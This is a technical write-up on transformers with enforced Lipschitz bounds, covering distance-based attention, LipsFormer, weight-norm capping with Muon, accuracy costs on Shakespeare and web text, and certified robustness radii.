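Researchers have trained transformers with Lipschitz bounds of 10 or less. A small one that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time did at least as well as an ordinary model. A 145-million-parameter one trained on web text predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39 percent for a model without such a limit.

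A small Lipschitz constant requires changing what made the earlier bounds so large. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, LayerNorm has a large derivative when σ is small, each residual addition contributes a factor of 1 + L, and ordinary training doesn't limit the norms of the weight matrices.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance. In their L2 attention, the score of token j for token i is

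sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d

and softmax turns the scores into weights as before. One matrix produces both queries and keys, so qᵢ = kᵢ. A token is then at distance zero from itself, and no other token can have a higher score.

Dot-product attention is steep when a token splits its attention between tokens that are far apart. With L2 attention, a distant token gets exponentially little weight. To see how much this helps, let the score of a token at distance r be −r². The worst case has all n − 1 other tokens at the same distance, which makes the weighted average of the squared distances

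(n − 1)r² / (exp(r²) + n − 1)

As r grows, this rises and then falls. Its maximum m solves m · exp(m + 1) = n − 1, which gives 4.4 for 1,024 tokens and 10.5 for a million. The variance under the attention weights cannot exceed m, whereas in dot-product attention it could grow like R² without limit.

Take the three tokens (0, R, −R) from the earlier proof, with R = 10. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.3 moves its dot-product attention output to 9.5 but its L2 attention output only to 0.3, because L2 attention gives the two distant tokens almost no weight.

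For one head whose matrices have norm 1, the Euclidean bound is

Lip ≤ √(n/d) · (4m + 1)

With 1,024 tokens and a head of width 64, the Euclidean bound for L2 attention is about 75 and holds for all inputs without normalization. A dot-product head with the same norms has a bound of about 5,300 when its inputs are LayerNorm's outputs. Part of the gap comes from an extra matrix in L2 attention, which here shrinks the output at least eightfold. Undoing that shrinkage would raise the L2 bound to about 600. The Euclidean bound grows with the number of tokens n like √n · log n, while a similar bound for the ∞-norm grows only like log n.

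The guarantee fails if queries and keys come from different matrices. Suppose every query is zero, every key equals its token, and the two tokens are R and −R. Both keys are at distance R from the query, so the tokens get equal weight. If the score is minus the squared distance, the derivative of the output with respect to the first token is ½ − R², which is −99.5 at R = 10.

Tying the matrices prevents any token from attending more strongly to another token than to itself, which rules out a head that attends mainly to the previous token.

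For a fixed sequence length, Castin and colleagues suggest keeping dot-product attention and dividing its output by its Lipschitz bound. But with a bound of 5,500, a head whose outputs had length 27.7 would add a vector of length 0.005 to the residual stream.

### LipsFormer

LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes several parts of the transformer. Its attention scores are a constant τ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, so they stay between −τ and τ however long the vectors are. It replaces LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale and bias but doesn't divide by σ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest learned scale.

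Each sublayer computes x + αF(x), where α starts at one divided by the number of sublayers. With 24 sublayers, if each F has Lipschitz constant 1, the product bound starts at (1 + 1/24)²⁴ ≈ 2.7, compared with 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million when α = 1.

LipsFormer's bound grows during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) adapted LipsFormer to text in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* and calculated a bound of about 10¹³⁰ after training. LipsFormer divides the weight matrices by their spectral norms at the start but lets them grow afterwards. The values of α also grow. Their largest entries were typically around 0.5 for attention and 0.15 for MLPs, which would raise the product from 2.7 to about 700 even if every unit had a constant of 1.

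The attention units were much steeper than that. To compute a cosine, the model divides each query and key by its length. As with LayerNorm, this puts a factor of 1/√ε into the bound, which is 1,000 for the value of ε that Newhouse and colleagues used. With their other settings and matrices of norm 1, LipsFormer's formula gives an attention constant of about 400 million. The official code sets ε to zero, which may leave no finite bound.

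### Averaged residuals and smaller attention scores

Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, wanted learning rates that stay suitable as a model gets wider and deeper. For a stack of N sublayers, they replace the residual sum x + F(x) with a weighted average:

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · F(x)

If F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so do the average and a stack of any depth. In a stack of 24 such sublayers, the identity path alone carries 36 percent of an edit to the end.

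Averaging also limits how fast the slope can change. Large and colleagues prove that if each unit's slope is at most 1 and changes by at most γ times the distance moved, the same limit γ holds for the whole stack. The earlier method of sampling slopes along an edit's path needs this kind of limit.

A stack with a constant of 1 would also make replacement models safer. In the error bound Andric uses, later blocks multiply the error of an earlier replacement. If every block had a constant of at most 1, the errors would only add up. Andric has to assume this condition because nobody can currently prove it for ordinary transformer blocks.

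For attention, Large and colleagues divide the dot product by d instead of √d. If a query and a key each have an RMS size of at most 1, their dot product is at most d in absolute value, so every score lies between −1 and 1. They prove that attention then has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the max-token RMS norm, counting changes to queries, keys and values separately. Since an edit to the residual stream changes all three, multiplying the output by 1/3 brings the constant back to 1.

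Keeping attention scores between −1 and 1 forces attention to be very diffuse. The largest weight is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest, so in a sequence of 1,024 tokens no token can receive more than about 0.7 percent of the attention.

This depends on activations and weights having unit size. Doubling the queries, keys and values would raise the Lipschitz constant with respect to them from 1 to 4. Large and colleagues initialize the weights with unit norms but do not enforce those norms during training.

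### Residual sublayers that cannot separate two inputs

The factor 1 + L allows for a unit that pushes two nearby inputs further apart. One can also choose a unit that never does. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use MLP sublayers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b)

The Jacobian of such a sublayer is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖². If τ is at most 2/‖W‖², the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, so the sublayer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The residual rule, which ignores the minus sign, gives a bound as high as 3.

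This update is a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Furuya and colleagues build attention in the same way:

x − η · (P₁Ax₁ + … + PₙAxₙ)

The weights Pⱼ are proportional to exp(x · Axⱼ), so the vectors Axⱼ serve as both keys and values. The derivative of the sublayer's output with respect to the query x is then the identity minus η times a covariance matrix. In ordinary attention, a large covariance makes the output very sensitive to the query. This sublayer subtracts the covariance term, and η is small enough that a change in the query never produces a larger change in the output.

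The constant of 1 holds only when the query changes and the context stays fixed. A feature edit in self-attention changes both, because the edited token is part of its own context and the contexts of later tokens. For changes in the context, Furuya and colleagues prove that there is a finite constant, which depends on the domain and the depth. They cite another 2026 design that uses a related construction with implicit steps to make a whole self-attention layer 1-Lipschitz.

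The paper's main theorem states that transformers built from these layers can approximate, as closely as desired, any single-output function on a bounded domain whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in the query and C in the context, where the 1-Wasserstein distance compares contexts. The approximating transformer obeys the same two Lipschitz limits.

The proof shows that for any two such networks, other such networks compute their maximum and minimum. It also shows that for any two inputs and any two output values the Lipschitz limits allow, some such network produces those values at those inputs. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that these networks can approximate the target function.

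Requiring a small constant therefore excludes only functions whose own constants are larger. Finding and certifying such a network is a separate problem. The largest safe η depends on the inputs each layer can receive, which Furuya and colleagues say are hard to estimate. The theorem also allows the first and last linear maps to have large norms, as long as the complete function obeys the limits, so a product bound might never show that the constant is small. The theorem covers a single logit or logit difference, but not a whole logit vector.

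### Capping the weights during training

Newhouse and colleagues enforce the limits throughout training. They use averaged residuals and 1/d attention scaling, remove every normalization layer, and divide the GeLU activation function by its maximum slope, 1.1289. After every training step, they bring each weight matrix back under a norm cap, σ_max.

Capping the norms of the weight matrices works best with Muon, an optimizer that replaces each weight update with a matrix whose singular values are all about equal. The update's norm then can't exceed a known multiple of the learning rate, so the cap has to undo only a small, known amount of growth in the weight norm. AdamW, the usual optimizer, doesn't guarantee such a bound.

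The simplest cap is spectral normalization, which divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. Newhouse and colleagues also introduce a spectral soft cap, which mainly shrinks the large singular values. It applies two polynomials to the matrix, one after the other:

p₁(x) = x − αx³ and p₂(x) = x + αx³

The product WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's, so a few matrix multiplications apply the polynomials to all the singular values at once. Solving a quartic equation gives the smallest α that keeps the matrix's singular values under the cap.

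Suppose singular values are capped at 1 and an update can add up to 0.1 to them. With α = 0.159, the soft cap reduces a singular value of 1.1 to 1 and barely changes one of 0.5, reducing it to 0.498. Dividing the whole matrix by 1.1 would reduce the 0.5 to 0.45.

In a sweep of 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon gave lower loss at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two of the image classifiers had 45 percent accuracy, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

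### How Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound

Without LayerNorm, nothing resets the size of the residual stream, so the calculation needs two steps. The first bounds the RMS size of every token at every depth. The embeddings have a size of at most 1, each unit multiplies the size by at most the product of its weight norms, and the residual average combines the old size with the new one.

The second step multiplies the constants of the sublayers. If a unit has constant L and weight α in the average, its sublayer contributes a factor of

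(1 − α) + αL

For attention, L depends on the sizes from the first step. It includes the size of the values times the larger of the query and key sizes, so it grows with the square of the stream's size.

When all weight norms are 1, the stream never grows, every sublayer has a factor of about 1, and depth doesn't matter. With larger caps on the norms, the possible size of the stream grows exponentially with depth, and every attention unit's factor includes the square of that size.

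### Results on Shakespeare and web text

The Shakespeare model has three blocks and a width of 256. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached 60 percent accuracy and a loss of 1.29. With a bound of about 6, its best loss was 1.20. The published baseline has a loss of 1.47, but it is larger, was trained for longer with a different optimizer, and may not have been carefully tuned.

For web text, Newhouse and colleagues started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. The table shows their main results for models with 145 million parameters.

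| Model | Norm cap | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Capped | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Capped | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Capped | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

All of these models trained on 0.7 billion tokens except the last, which needed 2.8 billion to match the baseline. The same architecture failed to train without caps, so the caps stabilized training as normalization usually does.

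### Dividing the logits by K

A model's Lipschitz constant alone is a poor measure of its robustness, because rescaling the logits can set the constant to any value. Dividing all the logits by K turns a K-Lipschitz model into a 1-Lipschitz one without changing the ranking of the tokens, so accuracy stays the same. For example, the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ becomes 1-Lipschitz in this way and keeps its 39.5 percent accuracy.

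Dividing the logits by a constant lowers the Lipschitz constant K, but it shrinks every lead by the same factor. The edit length below which the top token is guaranteed not to change depends only on the ratio of its lead to K, so it stays the same. For example, suppose the top token leads by 5 logits and K = 10 in the Euclidean norm. No edit shorter than 5/(10√2) ≈ 0.35 can change the top token. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the lead to 0.5 and K to 1, which gives the same limit of 0.35.

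*Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey by Brau, Piras and colleagues (October 2026), compares two image classifiers on the same picture. In an ordinary network, the top class led by 10.2, but an image change of length about 0.07 was enough to erase the lead. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Scaling down the logits changes the probabilities in the same way as raising the softmax temperature. A language model can give one token a high probability only if that token's logit is several units above the others. The capped web-text model therefore multiplies its final logits by 8, which accounts for most of its Lipschitz bound of 10.

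### What a bound of 10 means for one logit

The bound of 10 uses RMS sizes for both the input and the output. An edit of length 10 to a token of width 768 has an RMS size of 0.36, so the logits can change by at most 3.6 in RMS size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the logit vector can move a Euclidean distance of up to 3.6 × √50,257 ≈ 809, and in principle all of that change could fall on one logit. The bound of 10 therefore corresponds to K = 81 in the terms of the running example.

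The limit for a typical logit is lower. An unembedding matrix with an RMS norm of 1 has rows whose mean squared length is at most 1. The sublayers contribute a factor of about 10/8, so the final stream moves by at most 12.5. With the factor of 8, a logit whose row has length 1 then changes by at most 100.

This is much better than the 3 × 10⁶³ for the ordinary network in the running example, and it is below the capped model's own range cap, about 443 for such a row. But two perpendicular rows of length 1 give a limit of 141 on the logit difference. A lead of 5 is safe only against edits shorter than 0.35, about 1.3 percent of the length of a full-sized token.

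The Shakespeare model comes closer to a useful certificate because its vocabulary has only about 65 characters. With a bound of 2, an edit of RMS size 0.36 can change one logit by at most 5.8 and a logit difference by at most 8.2. No edit smaller than about 22 percent of a full-sized token can overturn a logit lead of 5.

These figures need correcting because the published bounds assume that embeddings have an RMS size of at most 1. An edit of size 0.36 can raise the RMS size to 1.36, which increases the constant of each attention unit by a factor of up to 1.85. Averaging dilutes this effect, so the bound rises by a factor of about 1.5 over the twelve attention sublayers of the web-text model.

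An edit at a middle layer passes through only the later sublayers, so its bound must be calculated from those alone. The bound from the embeddings may be too small, because an early sublayer with a factor below 1 could have lowered the end-to-end bound. In the model with a cap of 1, every factor is close to 1, so the limit is still about 10 at any depth. Halfway through the network, six attention units remain and the correction falls to about 1.2.

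The bound of 10 has two smaller problems. The appendix divides the MLP's constant by 1.1289 even though the rescaled GeLU already has a slope of at most 1, and removing the extra division raises the bound by about 6 percent. Newhouse and colleagues also report that their fast approximation of spectral normalization leaves norms about 10 percent above the cap.

### A real cost or a loose bound?

Most of the 10²⁶⁴ comes from looseness in the bound. Setting every norm in that model to its cap of 16 and repeating the two steps gives roughly 10²⁷⁵ for the 24 sublayers, close to the published figure. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumed activation size.

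| Largest RMS size of a token | Bound for 24 sublayers |
|---|---|
| As large as the weights allow, up to 10²⁰ | 10²⁷⁵ |
| 160 | 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 1 | 10⁵⁴ |

In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation entry exceeded 160, so no token's RMS size did either. About 168 of the 275 orders of magnitude therefore come from activations far larger than any that Newhouse and colleagues observed. This limit might not hold for other inputs, but a designer could enforce it by scaling any vector with a larger RMS size down to 160. This scaling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and would not have changed the model's output on that batch.

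A network with small activations can still have a large slope. For example, tanh(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope of 1,000 at zero. Even with unit-sized activations, the estimated Lipschitz bound is 10⁵⁴, because it assumes that every layer amplifies changes as much as its weight norms allow. It is unknown how close the trained network can come to this bound.

This training method caused the drop from 39.4 to 21.2 percent, but it is stricter than a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. A network whose matrices have large norms can still have a small constant if its layers stretch different directions. Capping every matrix's norm at 1 excludes such networks and, with 1/d scaling, keeps attention diffuse.

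Predicting the next word doesn't obviously require a large constant. If replacing one word must turn a 5-logit lead into a 5-logit deficit, the logit vector has to move by at least 10/√2 ≈ 7.1. Two embeddings of length 27.7 can be up to 55.4 apart, so a K of 0.13 would be enough, which is below the 0.35 needed in the running example. A real model has to respond to many words and contexts at once, so it may need a much larger constant.

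The experiments do not show how accurate a web-text model with a Lipschitz constant of 10 could be. For the larger capped models, no reported bound falls between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵. Newhouse and colleagues also chose the norm cap and the scales of the attention scores and logits by trial and error, and say they found no principled way to set them.

### The state of certified transformers

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-based image classifier they cite, scales to billions of parameters. It mixes information between positions by shifting the image, so it needs no attention.

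Training for large leads matters as much as limiting the Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its leads can have certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Certified image classifiers therefore use losses that reward a lead of at least the product of √2, the Lipschitz constant and the desired radius.

Brau and colleagues also warn that power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. In one demonstration, a published method certified a model as robust on 98.42 percent of test images at a radius where attacks succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58 percent. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above.

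### Designs from November 2026

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) derives Lipschitz constants for several parts of current language models. One proposal keeps RMSNorm but sets ε to the square of its scale, which gives it a constant of 1. With a scale of 1, ε is then 1 instead of 0.00001, and a token of RMS size 1 comes out with size 0.71. A model trained this way from the start can adapt to the smaller output. Another normalization leaves small vectors unchanged and gradually limits the size of large ones.

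Many recent models use an MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of its input coordinate by coordinate. Like the dot product in attention, this product has no global Lipschitz constant unless the input is bounded. The largest coordinate of one function can magnify a change in the other, and that coordinate depends on the longest row of a weight matrix. Pethick's bound therefore combines row lengths with spectral norms.

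In a test on a single SwiGLU block with ten artificial classes, limiting both quantities gave certified radii 1.2 times as large as limiting spectral norms alone did, at 70 percent accuracy. The advantage disappeared when the task depended on only a few rows. Pethick's language-model experiments test training speed.

For attention, Pethick uses a variant in which the weights that each token receives also sum to 1. In ordinary attention, all tokens can attend to the same one, which produces the factor √n. The constraint rules this out and gives a bound that doesn't depend on sequence length. This variant doesn't work with GPT-2's causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, which uses up all the attention it may receive. The second token must then attend only to itself too, and so on through the sequence.

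Pethick mainly studies recurrent-depth models, which apply the same block T repeatedly to a state z and add the encoded input u back in each time:

new z = βu + (1 − β)T(z)

If T has Lipschitz constant L and (1 − β)L is below 1, every step shrinks the difference between two states. With β = ½ and L = 1.5, an edit to the state shrinks to at most 75 percent of its length at each step, and to at most about 0.1 percent of its original length after 24 steps. An edit to u is applied again at every step, but it moves the state by at most twice the edit's length.

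Some existing models add their input back to the state and apply a learned block S to the sum. This is equivalent to β = ½ with T(z) = S(2z), so T has twice the Lipschitz constant of S. The guarantee therefore requires S to have a constant below 1, which ordinary attention and MLP units do not ensure.
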